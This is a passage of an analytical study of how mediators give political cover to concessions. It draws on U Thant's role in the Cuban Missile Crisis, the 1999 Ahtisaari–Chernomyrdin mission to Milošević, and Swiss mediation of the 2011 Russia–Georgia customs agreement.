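### The statement Kennedy kept in reserve

Kennedy was the one under pressure to concede over the 15 Jupiter missiles that the United States had stationed in Turkey. Turkey's government had resisted earlier attempts to remove them, and on 27 October it sharply rejected Khrushchev's proposal to trade them for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Many of Kennedy's advisers also opposed linking the two. Kennedy told them that the Jupiters had little military use and that to any rational man the exchange would look like "a very fair trade".

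In 1987 Rusk revealed the Cordier ploy, Kennedy's plan for making that trade in public. He described it in a letter to a conference of historians and former officials in Florida, which the Los Angeles Times reported in *Would Have Made '62 Swap With Khrushchev, Rusk Says*. On Kennedy's instructions, Rusk had called Andrew Cordier, a former senior UN official then at Columbia University, and dictated a statement in which Thant would propose the trade. Cordier was to give Thant the text only after a further signal from Washington, but "that step was never taken," Rusk wrote.

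If Rusk had sent the signal, Kennedy could have told Americans that he was accepting a United Nations plan. Dorn and Pauk add that Khrushchev would have found such a plan harder to reject. Kennedy was arranging for Thant to make it easier for him to concede, as he had used Thant to do for Khrushchev two days earlier.

There is less evidence for this plan than for the appeal about the ships. Rusk said that only he, Kennedy and Cordier had known of it, and Kennedy and Cordier were dead by 1987. Ball, who heard the letter read out, said that Kennedy's former advisers were astonished. The State Department's *Memorandum of telephone conversation between Nitze and Ball, October 26* offers some support from the time. In it, Ball says he is studying the Turkish missiles at the president's request, in case Kennedy later wants to consider a trade.

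Catterall cites British records showing that Cordier, at Rusk's prompting, made proposals in New York on 25 October for inspections in both Turkey and Cuba. Either the plan of 27 October grew out of an earlier approach or Rusk remembered a simplified version of events.

It is also not certain that Kennedy would have sent the signal. Rusk described the plan as one of several options, along with a tighter blockade. The Stanford historian Barton Bernstein thought the plan suggested that Kennedy was more afraid of war than some admirers had argued and more flexible than some critics had.

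A proposal from Thant might have satisfied many American voters and most UN members, but Turkey would still have lost its missiles. James Blight, who organised the Florida conference, thought a public trade could have looked like a willingness to "sell out the Turks" and shaken NATO's trust in American protection. Rusk and Ball disagreed because the Jupiters were obsolete and due to be removed anyway. Raymond Garthoff, a former State Department specialist, said the allied governments did not value the missiles much.

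Kennedy's conduct after the crisis suggests he took the domestic risk seriously. Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson and the Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022) describes an article by two journalists close to him, Stewart Alsop and Charles Bartlett, which accused Stevenson of wanting to trade American bases for Cuban ones. Kennedy had secretly made much the same trade. Robert Kennedy had also told Dobrynin that the promise would be cancelled if the Soviets mentioned it, so Khrushchev could not defend himself at home by citing his best gain.

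### What Thant could not do for Castro

Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba without telling Fidel Castro beforehand. He also agreed to let UN inspectors check the work there. Thant flew to Havana on 30 October to win Castro's consent, an idea that Catterall traces to British diplomats. Kennedy suspended the quarantine for the visit.

Castro refused any UN inspection as an invasion of Cuban sovereignty. He had already demanded that the United States end its economic blockade, its subversion, the armed raids on Cuba and its flights through Cuban airspace, and that it give up its naval base at Guantánamo.

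American officials had hoped that Thant could make inspection easier to accept. Harlan Cleveland, an assistant secretary of state, later said it was important "that the question be put and that it not be put by us". Thant's involvement had made it easier for Khrushchev to concede, but Castro had no part in the bargain and knew that the two superpowers had already settled it. He would also have had to admit foreign inspectors, a visible loss to Cubans. Thant had little to offer in return. In November he suggested that the United States allow inspection of the Cuban exiles' camps, but the Americans refused.

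Thant's visit had some smaller results. Castro agreed to return the body of the U-2's pilot and to cut criticism of Khrushchev over the inspections from a broadcast. Keller (2019), in *'Responsibility of the Great Ones'*, notes that Castro moderated his public statements after the meetings but stayed bitter towards the Soviets for years.

Castro's refusal to admit UN inspectors also made it harder for Khrushchev to present the withdrawal as a concession to the UN rather than to the United States. Soviet leaders preferred UN inspectors to American ones and had pressed Castro hard to admit them. Without them, Soviet crews had to pull back the canvas on their decks at sea so that American ships and aircraft could count the missiles. Thant had suggested that the Red Cross inspect the ships instead, and both superpowers had at first agreed, but the American count at sea made that unnecessary.

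The last dispute concerned the Il-28s, Soviet bombers that the Americans considered offensive weapons. The Soviet government said they had been a gift to Cuba, and Castro would not give them back. Khrushchev's deputy, Anastas Mikoyan, spent weeks in Havana trying to change Castro's mind, while Kennedy kept some 140,000 troops ready and considered cutting off Cuba's oil. On 19 November Castro gave way in a letter to Thant, accepting the Soviet decision to withdraw the bombers. Kennedy lifted the quarantine the next day.

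Castro addressed that concession to Thant, but Soviet pressure seems to have produced it. On 22 November Mikoyan also persuaded Castro that Cuba could not keep the Soviet Union's short-range nuclear missiles, which the Americans had not detected. Neither Thant nor the Americans knew of that agreement, so Thant could not have helped Castro explain it.

### The five questions

The first, second, third and fifth questions have fairly short answers, though they differ for each concession.

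| What the target conceded | To whom it was addressed | What the public learned | Whether it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet ships would stay away from the quarantine line | Thant | *Pravda* printed Thant's appeal and Khrushchev's reply | Mostly, although the *Grozny* sailed on towards the line |
| Soviet missiles would leave Cuba | Kennedy | Radio Moscow announced it, in return for a promise not to invade | Yes |
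| American missiles would leave Turkey | Khrushchev, through Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin | Nothing about a trade | Yes, by April 1963 |
| The Il-28 bombers would leave Cuba | Kennedy by Khrushchev, Thant by Castro | Kennedy announced Khrushchev's decision | Yes |

The promise not to invade Cuba was less secure. The negotiators drafted declarations but never signed them, and Castro complained to Thant on 26 November that the Americans were using his refusal to allow inspection as a pretext to break the promise.

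It is also unclear which audience Khrushchev needed to satisfy. His government controlled the Soviet press, and his colleagues in the Presidium knew about the military danger. In December he told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that Kennedy had given him the assurances he wanted for Cuba, but he did not mention Turkey. His pose as a peacemaker seems to have worked best in the non-aligned countries, where, Catterall writes, many people regarded him rather than Kennedy as the statesman of the crisis. He did better abroad than one would expect from the Japanese survey experiments.

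The fourth question, what else explains the timing, is the hardest for Dorn and Pauk, who argue that Thant was crucial. Khrushchev's order of 23 October explains why the missile ships turned back. Fear of an American attack explains the withdrawal of the missiles from Cuba better than anything Thant did. The secret promise on Turkey cannot have prompted the decision to retreat, because Khrushchev had already told the Presidium that they must retreat when Dobrynin's report of the offer arrived. According to Dorn and Pauk, the report then reinforced his decision.

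Dorn and Pauk also credit Thant with promoting the settlement's central exchange, in which the Soviet Union would remove its missiles from Cuba and the United States would promise not to invade. He suggested it to the Security Council on 24 October, the day before Khrushchev raised it in the Presidium. Thant said he took the idea from a speech by Cuba's president, Osvaldo Dorticós. Dorn and Pauk acknowledge that a Soviet official may have suggested it to him, in which case Khrushchev was using Thant much as Kennedy did.

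Catterall objects that accounts of Thant as an unsung mediator overlook how far he was responding to others. Non-aligned governments prompted his first appeal, Kennedy his second, and British diplomats his trip to Havana. This weakens the case that Thant designed the settlement, but it matters less to his role in giving Khrushchev political cover. Khrushchev needed a respectable figure to make the request, and a mediator can do that with a demand someone else thought of.

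The clearest evidence that Thant changed anyone's behaviour concerns the Americans. On the night of 24 October, the navy was planning to challenge the *Bucharest* at 2 a.m. According to the Office of the Historian's record of their call, Bundy told Ball that if Thant was going to make an appeal, they ought to leave the ship alone through the night. Kennedy told Macmillan the next evening that he did not want to sink a ship while Thant was supposedly arranging for the Russians to stay away. On 26 October, Rusk argued for giving Thant's talks another 24 hours before adding fuel to the list of banned cargoes.

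Kennedy was under pressure to board a Soviet ship, and the talks gave him a reason to wait that he could defend to his advisers. But that same day he told the British ambassador that the Soviets were still building the missile sites and that he could not give Thant much more time.

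## Case history: the Ahtisaari–Chernomyrdin mission to Belgrade, 1999

In June 1999, Ahtisaari and Chernomyrdin took NATO's full demands to Milošević in person, whereas U Thant had dealt with Khrushchev by letter. The two mediators read him the demands across a table in Belgrade and left the next day with his agreement.

The dispute concerned Kosovo, a province of Serbia where most people were Albanian. Slobodan Milošević was president of Yugoslavia, which by then consisted only of Serbia and Montenegro. In early 1999, Western governments and Russia negotiated a settlement at Rambouillet, in France, under which Kosovo would govern itself and a NATO-led force would keep the peace. Milošević refused to sign. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March, and Serbian forces drove some 700,000 Albanians into Macedonia and Albania.

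Milošević had built his career on Serb rule in Kosovo, which Serbs regarded as the cradle of their culture. In *The Conflict over Kosovo*, a study for the US Air Force by the American research institute RAND, Hosmer (2001) argues that Milošević might have lost power if he had signed the Rambouillet text without a fight. The study quotes the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin, who recalled that Milošević wanted to look like a "winner" in any settlement.

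### Someone to surrender to

Russia opposed the bombing, and Milošević counted on its protection. In mid-April President Boris Yeltsin made Chernomyrdin, a former prime minister, his envoy for the Balkans. Chernomyrdin spent nine hours with Milošević and then, on 26 April, spoke by phone with US Vice President Al Gore.

The Clinton Library's *Draft Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1999) records what Gore and Chernomyrdin said. Milošević would accept an international force, but he wanted the United Nations in charge of it and some of his own troops and police to stay. Gore insisted on a complete Serbian withdrawal. He was much more flexible about labels, saying that the force did not need "a NATO sign over the door" or NATO patches on its uniforms. Chernomyrdin agreed about the sign and the patches. More than five weeks before the settlement, the two governments were already discussing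 which parts of NATO's demand they could relabel.

During talks in Washington in early May, Chernomyrdin and Gore discussed who should receive Milošević's concession. According to a record released by the Clinton Library (1999), Chernomyrdin asked, "To whom should he surrender?" and Gore mentioned several possibilities, including Martti Ahtisaari, the president of Finland. Strobe Talbott, the US deputy secretary of state, recalled in his memoirs that Chernomyrdin asked for a neutral figure to accept Milošević's sword (cited in Bisenic, *FEUILLETON 25 Years of NATO Bombing of Serbia (27)*). In another exchange, translated in Kosovo Online's *FEUILLETON 25 Years since NATO Bombing of Serbia (Part 30)*, Gore suggested that a UN resolution could give Milošević political cover, or a "fig leaf".

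The obvious candidate was Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General. *Operation Balkans* (Vesikansa, 1999), a Finnish magazine account that draws on interviews with participants, reports that someone proposed him at a breakfast on 4 May and that Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, blocked the idea. She feared that Milošević would entangle the UN in his manoeuvres. Albright instead proposed Ahtisaari, who had helped bring Namibia to independence, knew Milošević from peace talks on Bosnia and got on well with Moscow. Finland did not belong to NATO and was about to take over the presidency of the European Union. Albright quietly told her American colleagues that Ahtisaari would not undermine NATO's demands.

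In *Strobe Talbott*, a Frontline television interview, Talbott describes Chernomyrdin as the hammer that would pound Milošević and Ahtisaari as the anvil. Chernomyrdin represented Russia, Yugoslavia's patron, so he could convince Milošević that no help was coming. But NATO could not rely on him to deliver its terms unaltered. The paper he and Milošević agreed on 30 April left the international presence to be negotiated later between Yugoslavia and the UN. With Ahtisaari in the room, Milošević would hear the same terms from both men, and he could give his acceptance to a representative of Europe rather than to NATO, which was bombing him.

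### What Russia gave up near Bonn

Milošević could play several sets of terms against one another, because the European Union, the UN, NATO and the Group of Eight (the seven leading industrial democracies and Russia) had each stated their own. From mid-May, Talbott, Chernomyrdin and Ahtisaari met in Helsinki and Moscow to agree on a single text. They kept an empty chair at the table as a reminder that Milošević still had to accept the text.

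Talbott and Chernomyrdin disagreed on two main points. NATO wanted all Serbian soldiers, police and paramilitaries out of Kosovo, and the Russians resisted the word "all". NATO also insisted on forming the core of the peacekeeping force, because it thought Albanian refugees would not go home otherwise.

Chernomyrdin returned to Belgrade on 28 May without Ahtisaari. According to Hosmer, Milošević still insisted on keeping 15,000 troops and 10,000 police in Kosovo, alongside a UN-commanded force from countries that had not attacked Yugoslavia. The Irish Times' *How the peace was won* reports that Chernomyrdin and Milošević agreed at this meeting to put any deal to a parliamentary vote, so that Milošević could spread the responsibility for it.

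Jamestown Foundation's *Diplomatic Roller-Coaster Ride over Kosovo* traces Moscow's change of course to 30 May, when Yeltsin told Chernomyrdin and the foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, to find a way out of the deadlock. On 1 June the three negotiators met at Petersberg, a German government guest house near Bonn, and argued until four in the morning without reaching a firm agreement. A few hours later Chernomyrdin reportedly received new instructions, and the Russians wrote "all" into their own draft.

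Russia also accepted NATO's central role in the force and dropped its demand that the bombing stop before the withdrawal began. Yeltsin's government could not easily endorse NATO's leadership in the body of the document, so the negotiators put it in a footnote. Talbott justified this by saying that Milošević's job was to leave Kosovo and that the others would decide who came in afterwards. At Chernomyrdin's request, Talbott also promised that the bombing would stop if Milošević accepted the terms and carried them out.

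Yeltsin had his own reasons to end the war. Russia needed new loans from the International Monetary Fund and wanted Western lenders to reschedule about $31 billion of debt, and Yeltsin was due to meet Western leaders in Cologne later that month. Hosmer thinks fear of a NATO ground invasion mattered most. An invasion would have put Yeltsin under heavy pressure at home to help the Serbs militarily, and Talbott had taken care to remind Chernomyrdin that NATO had not ruled one out.

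### Two days in Belgrade

Before the envoys took off on 2 June, Ahtisaari announced that they had reached a "largely common position", as RFE/RL (1999) reported from Bonn. Vesikansa writes that a few days earlier Russia and the West had also used Peter Castenfelt, a Swedish-born businessman, to tell Milošević privately what to expect.

Milošević met Ahtisaari and Chernomyrdin with his ministers and generals. Ahtisaari read out the two-page text and handed it over. He told Milošević that Chernomyrdin had agreed to the terms and that they were not negotiable. He warned that if Milošević refused, the bombing would continue and the next offer would be worse.

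Milošević asked whether he could improve the text, and Ahtisaari said no. Hosmer reports that Milošević then asked first Chernomyrdin and then Ahtisaari whether this was what he had to do to get the bombing stopped, and both said yes. Sending both men mattered because Chernomyrdin's answer alone would not have bound the West, and if only Ahtisaari had said yes, Milošević could still have hoped that Moscow would get him something better.

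Ahtisaari turned down an invitation to dinner and told Milošević to talk to his own people. That night Milošević told the leaders of the main Serbian parties that they had no choice. Vojislav Šešelj, whose ultranationalist Radical Party was part of the government, argued with him until midnight and threatened to resign if NATO entered Kosovo. Milošević told him to do as he liked.

The next day the Serbian parliament approved the plan after a debate that the Jamestown Foundation's *Milosevic Agrees to Peace Terms; the West Reacts Warily* calls rowdy. Shortly after one o'clock Milošević told Ahtisaari that Yugoslavia accepted. The vote gave Milošević domestic political cover, which no foreign mediator could supply, though he had told the party leaders the answer the night before.

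### The terms compared with Rambouillet

Milošević's concessions are clearest in the differences between the text he refused in March and the terms he accepted in June, which the UN Security Council adopted in Resolution 1244.

| Issue | Rambouillet | June 1999 | Change for Belgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The UN's role | The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) oversees civilian affairs, and the Security Council only endorses the arrangements | The UN runs the civilian administration, and the force operates under UN auspices | Better |
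| NATO's place in the force | NATO forms and leads it | An "international security presence" with substantial NATO participation and a unified command | Mostly a new label |
| Where its troops may go | All of Yugoslavia | Kosovo only | Better |
| Kosovo's future | The will of the people helps to decide it after three years | Self-government within Yugoslavia, with no mention of a vote | Better on paper |
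| Serbian forces | They shrink over 180 to 365 days, leaving 2,500 border guards, 75 police and 50 customs agents | All leave within 11 days, and hundreds may return for limited tasks | Worse |

The limit on troop access was a real improvement for Belgrade. The Rambouillet text would have let NATO forces move, camp and use facilities anywhere in Yugoslavia, which Serbs could call an occupation. But Hosmer notes that Belgrade's leaders had not given this clause as a reason for refusing to sign. The change gave Milošević something he could show the public without taking away any access NATO needed for its work in Kosovo.

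The removal of the vote mattered more, because Serbs knew that the Albanian majority would choose independence. Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Had Hand in Milosevic’s Capitulation* counts this and the limit on access among the concessions that Russia had won from the West before the final talks. Belgrade's patron had therefore improved the terms as well as endorsed them. Hosmer reads the new wording as closing the path to independence, but the wording also required negotiators to take full account of the Rambouillet accords, which the Albanians could cite.

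UN control of the civilian administration was partly a substantive change, because Russia had a veto in the Security Council and Milošević believed from his experience in Bosnia that he could manipulate UN officials. On 3 May, in a conversation released by the Clinton Library (1999), the US national security adviser, Samuel Berger, even told the Russians that an outside administration and force were the only way Milošević could keep Kosovo. Yugoslavia would remain sovereign there, although it would no longer govern.

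Putting the troops under UN auspices changed much less, since NATO supplied most of them and commanded the force. An unsigned English text, *Kosovo Peace Plan* (1999), mentions "essential NATO participation" but lacks the footnote that Talbott describes and the word "all" in the clause on withdrawal. The text reads like a translation, so these omissions may be accidental, but a reader of that version would not have learned who would command the force.

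In June, Milošević accepted worse terms on Serbian forces than those he had refused in March. Rambouillet would have let him keep more than 2,600 personnel in Kosovo and take up to a year to withdraw the rest. It also listed powers that Yugoslavia would keep there, such as defence, customs and monetary policy, while the June terms contained no such list. Mediation that only made the old demand more respectable would not explain why Milošević agreed to a harsher one.

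### What Serbs heard

Milošević gave his acceptance to Ahtisaari and Chernomyrdin rather than to NATO. His generals still had to arrange the withdrawal with NATO officers at talks in Macedonia, but even there they signed an agreement with "the international security force (KFOR)", the new name for the NATO-led troops.

In a television address on 10 June, Milošević told Serbs, "We have not given up Kosovo." He said that the UN and the Group of Eight had guaranteed Yugoslavia's territory, that the question of independence was closed, and that the foreign troops would serve under UN auspices. He had conceded to Ahtisaari and Chernomyrdin, but he presented this to the public as entrusting the matter to the UN, and the passages that Hosmer quotes credit neither envoy. He also described the outcome as a service to the world, saying that Yugoslavia had brought the UN back to the centre of events.

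American officials publicly disputed that version. On 3 June, one said that the force had to have "NATO at its core" (NATO, 1999). A U.S. State Department spokesman complained of misleading propaganda from Belgrade and stressed that far fewer Serbian personnel would be in Kosovo than under the Rambouillet terms. The intended audience was the Kosovo Albanians, who had to believe that they could safely go home. Even a coercer that wants to keep quiet for the target's sake may need to reassure its own allies.

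The contradiction seems to have done Milošević little immediate harm. Hosmer found no demonstrations against the concessions, even by nationalists who had vowed never to let foreign troops into Kosovo. This is weak evidence that the UN gave Milošević useful cover, because the public had changed its mind before the envoys arrived. In early April, as many as 100,000 people gathered in Belgrade for concerts against the bombing, but by late May the audiences had shrunk to a few dozen. Opposition politicians were calling for a settlement, and people in towns that had long supported Milošević's party were protesting about the danger to soldiers in Kosovo.

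After eleven weeks of bombing, every Serb could understand why Milošević would concede. In Nguyen Cao's Japanese survey, a threat of war excused a retreat about as well as UN mediation did. Milošević had both excuses, and we cannot tell from the Serbian reaction how much each one mattered.

Russia, Serbia's patron, took some of the blame. In July General Nebojša Pavković, who had commanded the army in Kosovo, told discontented reservists that Russia had betrayed Serbia by telling it to accept NATO's plan or face destruction. This fits the argument that a patron makes a better scapegoat than a small neutral country. In Moscow, General Leonid Ivashov, a member of Chernomyrdin's own delegation, called the agreement a "sell-out". European Union leaders applauded Ahtisaari when he flew to their summit in Cologne.

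### Why he gave way in June

Hosmer argues that Milošević gave in mainly because he feared much heavier bombing. At the start of May NATO aircraft were flying about 150 strike missions a day. On 1 June they flew 319, and they could have flown about 1,000. NATO had also begun to do lasting damage to Serbia's power grid. Milošević could expect a dangerous winter, because about three-quarters of Yugoslav homes depended on electricity for heating, either directly or to pump water at district heating plants.

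The Serbian leaders overestimated what NATO was willing to do. They spoke of carpet bombing and razed cities, while NATO's commanders complained that their governments would not let them attack enough targets. Hosmer argues that the fear was nevertheless sincere, and cites Milošević and several of his officials. Some of these men had reason to exaggerate the threat afterwards, because it made the loss of Kosovo look like the price of saving the country from annihilation. The US Air Force, which sponsored the study, also had an interest in its conclusion. Hosmer acknowledges that without Serbian documents any conclusion remains somewhat speculative.

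Milošević accepted on 3 June, the day after Russia changed its position on the morning of 2 June. The bombing had been growing heavier for weeks, yet in late May he still wanted to keep 25,000 men in Kosovo, so fear of bombing does not by itself explain the date. The Independent's *War in Europe* dates his decision a week earlier, to Chernomyrdin's solo visit, but the demands Hosmer lists make this hard to believe.

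An official close to Milošević told an American reporter on 5 June that "when the Russians came in with this plan, that was it", and that a refusal would have brought carpet bombing the next day. Milošević said similarly in December 2000 that if he had rejected terms that Russia supported, the world would have dismissed the Serbs as impossible to reason with, and NATO could have bombed them as it pleased. Both accounts link the loss of Russian support to the fear of bombing. Until 2 June, Russian opposition had seemed to limit what NATO could do.

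There is less evidence that Milošević yielded to the threat of a ground invasion. NATO had not agreed to invade, and its commanders thought they would need 150,000 to 175,000 troops, who would have taken two or three months to assemble. However, The Independent reports that the envoys warned Milošević about an invasion, and President Bill Clinton had arranged to discuss ground forces with his military chiefs on 3 June. Hosmer found only one Yugoslav official who called an invasion the primary fear, and the American auditors who interviewed that official did not name him. The threat probably influenced Moscow more than Belgrade, by giving Yeltsin a reason to abandon Milošević.

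Kydd's example of a believable warning from a friend therefore needs correcting. Milošević seems to have taken Chernomyrdin seriously, but he and his officials later talked about the danger of bombing, not invasion.

Prospect's *Why Milosevic cracked* (1999) argues instead that Milošević thought he was giving up less than he appeared to. In its account, he and the Russians planned to keep north-east Kosovo for Serbia by putting Russian troops there outside NATO's control. On 2 June Russian television referred to a "virtual partition" of the province. Ten days later a Russian column reached Pristina, Kosovo's capital, ahead of NATO. A Moscow newspaper reported that 2,500 paratroopers were ready to follow.

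The theory explains the Russian dash better than it explains Milošević's decision. Prospect emphasizes a private meeting between him and Chernomyrdin on 28 May, but The Irish Times describes that day's talks as a gathering of generals and party allies, recorded on video. Talbott had heard of a secret deal but doubted it, because he and American generals had told the Russians for weeks that NATO would not accept a separate sector. Serbian officials also complained of betrayal immediately, before the plan could have failed. Milošević may well have hoped that Russian troops would protect Serbs or hold some ground for him, but no Serbian source in these accounts says that he conceded because Russia had promised this.

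### Cover and an ultimatum

The two envoys delivered an ultimatum. They allowed no changes to the text, and Ahtisaari told Milošević what would happen if he refused. The ultimatum also gave Milošević cover, because NATO was not represented at the talks, Ahtisaari spoke of the best offer that "the international community" could make, and the text put the UN's name on the force. Hosmer lists political cover among Milošević's reasons for accepting but calls it minimal.

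The threat seems to have been the main reason Milošević conceded. By June he was under so much pressure that he might have yielded directly to NATO before the winter, even without a mediator. Beardsley's finding that states in the most destructive conflicts seem to have less need for political cover supports this view. If so, the mission affected when Milošević conceded and how he presented the concession more than it affected the outcome. Ending the bombing earlier was still of great value to the people being bombed.

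Russia's endorsement was the mission's most important contribution, and it worked mainly by removing Belgrade's hope of better terms. Russia had also helped negotiate the Rambouillet accords, but its involvement did not persuade Milošević to sign them. Oleg Levitin, a former Russian diplomat whom Hosmer cites, thought that Moscow's stubborn support for the Yugoslav negotiators had sent Belgrade a false signal. A state has little reason to accept a proposal when the patron sponsoring it also appears to shield that state from the consequences of refusing. In June, Chernomyrdin sat beside Ahtisaari and confirmed that Russia would not seek better terms.

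"Neutral" describes neither man well. Finland was not in NATO, but Ahtisaari represented the European Union, and 11 of its 15 members were. His draft of the terms was a modified version of the American one. He defended NATO's leadership of the force as the only workable arrangement, and Talbott thought he was convinced that NATO's conditions were right. Chernomyrdin said his task was to protect Russia's interests, which by June no longer matched Milošević's.

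Ahtisaari was useful because his country was not bombing Yugoslavia, Moscow accepted him, and he told Milošević exactly what the West would accept. Milošević seems to have come to trust him on that last point. When the military talks in Macedonia nearly broke down a few days later, Ahtisaari telephoned Milošević, who spoke excellent English, and passed on the Western position directly.

### Whether the concession held

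Those talks stalled because Serbian officers tried to win back some of what Milošević had conceded. They wanted more police in Kosovo and Serbian border controls for returning refugees. NATO stepped up its air strikes while they argued, but extended the deadline for withdrawal from seven days to eleven. The two sides signed on 9 June. The next day, after Serbian troops had begun to leave, NATO stopped bombing and the Security Council passed Resolution 1244.

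The Russian army nearly upset the settlement. Ivanov and other officials in Moscow had assured Talbott that no Russian troops would enter Kosovo without an agreement with NATO. Talbott was flying home when he heard a Russian column was on its way from Bosnia, and he turned back. He was negotiating at the defence ministry in the early hours of 12 June when American officials watching television saw the Russians enter Pristina. Ivanov called it a mistake and said the troops would leave, but they occupied the airport for a week.

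Talbott came to believe the Russian military had acted deliberately to gain a stronger position in the talks, and he saw confusion among the officials he was negotiating with. The paratroopers never arrived, because Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria refused to let Russian aircraft through. On 18 June Russia agreed to spread its troops among the zones run by other countries. The affair exposed a risk in using a patron as mediator. Chernomyrdin could promise that his government supported the terms, but he did not control the generals who disliked them. Russia also wanted a place in the force that would carry out the terms.

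Serbian forces left Kosovo on schedule and stayed out, and the Albanian refugees went home. Much of Kosovo's Serb population fled, and Milošević could not hide this from the Serbs who took them in. His claim that the UN would protect everyone equally was no longer credible by the end of the summer.

Milošević stayed in office for 16 months after the settlement. He publicised the rebuilding of bridges that NATO had destroyed, and state television broadcast the reopening ceremonies. His aides told him that the economy was recovering and the public was grateful, so he called an election that he did not need to risk. He lost in September 2000, tried to stay in power, and resigned in October when the police and army would not save him. Hosmer attributes the defeat to Milošević's misjudgement of the public mood and gives no evidence that voters were punishing him for the concession in particular.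 Kosovo declared independence in February 2008, although Milošević had told Serbs that the question of its independence was closed.

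## Case history: Switzerland and agreements signed with a third party

NATO's bombing backed the terms that Ahtisaari and Chernomyrdin took to Belgrade. Switzerland makes no threats when it mediates, so it has to rely on its drafting and on both sides' willingness to deal with it. In 2011, three years after Russia and Georgia fought a war, that was enough to get them to sign a customs agreement, but they never put it into practice.

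### Postman, host and mediator

In FDFA's *Good offices* (2026), the Swiss foreign ministry counts protecting power mandates, hosting and mediation all as good offices.

Switzerland is the protecting power for the United States in Iran, a role the FDFA calls a "postman service". In Swissinfo's *What are Switzerland's good offices good for?*, Philippe Welti, a former Swiss ambassador to Iran, says the channel must work day and night and stay confidential. He adds that the messenger must pass on the message unchanged, with "nothing of me" in it.

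That rule makes Switzerland a reliable messenger but prevents it from providing political cover. The Swiss channel also carries threats, including one that clearly came from Iran rather than Switzerland. The Local quotes Mohammad Bagheri, then chief of staff of Iran's armed forces, as saying that Tehran had used the Swiss embassy to warn Washington that US bases would be at risk if it helped Israel's next action.

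Hosting helps a little more, because neither side has to travel to the other's capital. Switzerland hosted talks at Bürgenstock in June 2026, and Geneva is due to hold an AI summit in 2027. According to Swissinfo's *Why does Switzerland host peace talks?*, most of the meetings Switzerland hosts get no publicity and may deal with technical matters such as decommissioning weapons. A neutral venue spares a leader an embarrassing photograph, but the demands still come from the opponent.

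When Swiss diplomats mediate, they help write the terms, so a government can accept a proposal from Switzerland that it would refuse from its enemy. A protecting power mandate can lead to this role. Switzerland has represented Russia in Georgia and Georgia in Russia since 2009, and the Swiss government's *Successful mediation between Russia and Georgia by Switzerland* (2011) describes those mandates as the basis for its mediation. The mandates gave Swiss diplomats a working relationship with both governments.

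### What Russia and Georgia each gave up

Abkhazia and South Ossetia broke away from Georgia in the early 1990s. After defeating Georgia in the war of August 2008, Russia recognised both regions as independent states and stationed more than 7,000 troops there. Georgia considers them occupied territory. Georgia had belonged to the World Trade Organization (WTO) since 2000, and any member could block a new applicant, so it could keep out Russia, which had been trying to join since 1993.

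Georgia and Russia had been arguing about customs since before the war. In 2007 Georgia proposed a way to legalise the checkpoints on the Russian border at Adler, next to Abkhazia, and at the Roki tunnel, which leads into South Ossetia. *Cable 07TBILISI3098*, an American diplomatic cable published by WikiLeaks, predicted that the authorities in both regions would reject Georgian customs officers on land they considered their own. Once Russia had recognised the regions as states, it could hardly help Georgia put officers there. But if Georgia left the crossings to Russia and the local authorities, it would seem to accept that its border had moved.

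Georgia was the coercer in the WTO talks and Russia was the target. Russia had to let outsiders monitor its trade with two places that it called independent countries. Georgia also had to make concessions. It accepted monitors instead of its own customs officers and gave up its veto, a rare source of power over a much stronger neighbour.

### A border written as map coordinates

On 9 November 2011 the two governments signed the *Agreement between the Government of Georgia and the Government of the Russian Federation*, which covers customs and the monitoring of trade. It sets up three "trade corridors" and describes each one only by map coordinates, without naming any town, region or border. Civil.ge's *Georgia-Russia WTO Deal in Details* (2011) worked out where they lay:

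- The first runs from near Adler in Russia along the Abkhaz coast to the Georgian town of Zugdidi.
- The second runs from North Ossetia in Russia, through the Roki tunnel and South Ossetia, to the Georgian town of Gori.
- The third covers the crossing at Zemo Larsi–Kazbegi, on a stretch of border that neither government disputes.

A lorry driving from Russia to Zugdidi would stop first at a terminal near Adler. Russian customs officers would check it while employees of a neutral private company watched and made sure it had an electronic seal. The lorry would then drive through Abkhazia, tracked by satellite, to a second terminal, where Georgian officers would check it, again with the company present. Both terminals would be outside Abkhazia, so nobody had to decide which country's officers belonged at the disputed crossings.

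Under the agreement, each country's own officials kept control of customs, and the monitoring company could only recommend that they search a particular cargo. DW's *Home stretch* (2011) overstated this role when it reported that international monitors would act as customs agents in the disputed regions.

The arrangements for the company kept each government from having to answer directly to the other. Switzerland would draw up a list of candidate companies, consult both sides and choose one. Russia and Georgia would then sign separate contracts with the company, with Switzerland as witness, and pay into a trust fund that Switzerland managed. The company would report to a joint committee of Georgians, Russians and Swiss, but it was accountable to Switzerland. The Swiss terms of reference barred it from hiring Russian or Georgian citizens for its main work on site.

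### Who received the promises

Despite the large Swiss role, Russia and Georgia made their promises to each other. The customs agreement is a treaty between the two governments, and either can take the other to binding arbitration if the joint committee does not settle a dispute within a month. The treaty refers to Switzerland only as the "neutral third Party". Separate memoranda between Switzerland and each government defined the Swiss role.

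Because Switzerland had proposed the terms, neither Georgia nor Russia had to tell its public that it had accepted the other side's terms. Georgia's negotiator, Sergi Kapanadze, said in Civil.ge's *Georgia, Russia Sign WTO Deal* that Russia had accepted "the Swiss proposal" after hesitating. Russia's negotiator, Maksim Medvedkov, also spoke of agreeing to a Swiss-mediated proposal, according to Eurasian Law Breaking News' *Russia, Georgia Strike WTO Deal* (2011).

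### What each public heard

Medvedkov said the plan stayed within Russia's "principled position". Georgia's president, Mikheil Saakashvili, said international monitoring would begin within his country's recognised borders for the first time since independence. In *Crossing Borders, Validating Sovereignty*, Alexseev (2012) compared Georgian statements with those of Russian foreign ministry spokesman Alexander Lukashevich, who explained Moscow's reading in December 2011.

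| Issue | Georgia's account | Russia's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the monitors cover | Trade between Russia and all of Georgia, including both regions | Regional trade only, with no military shipments |
| Status of the two regions | They lie inside Georgia's recognised borders | They are independent customs territories with their own borders |
| Georgia's earlier demands | The agreement contains every element of monitoring that Georgia had asked for | Georgia has given up its claim to run border posts at the Russian edge of the regions |

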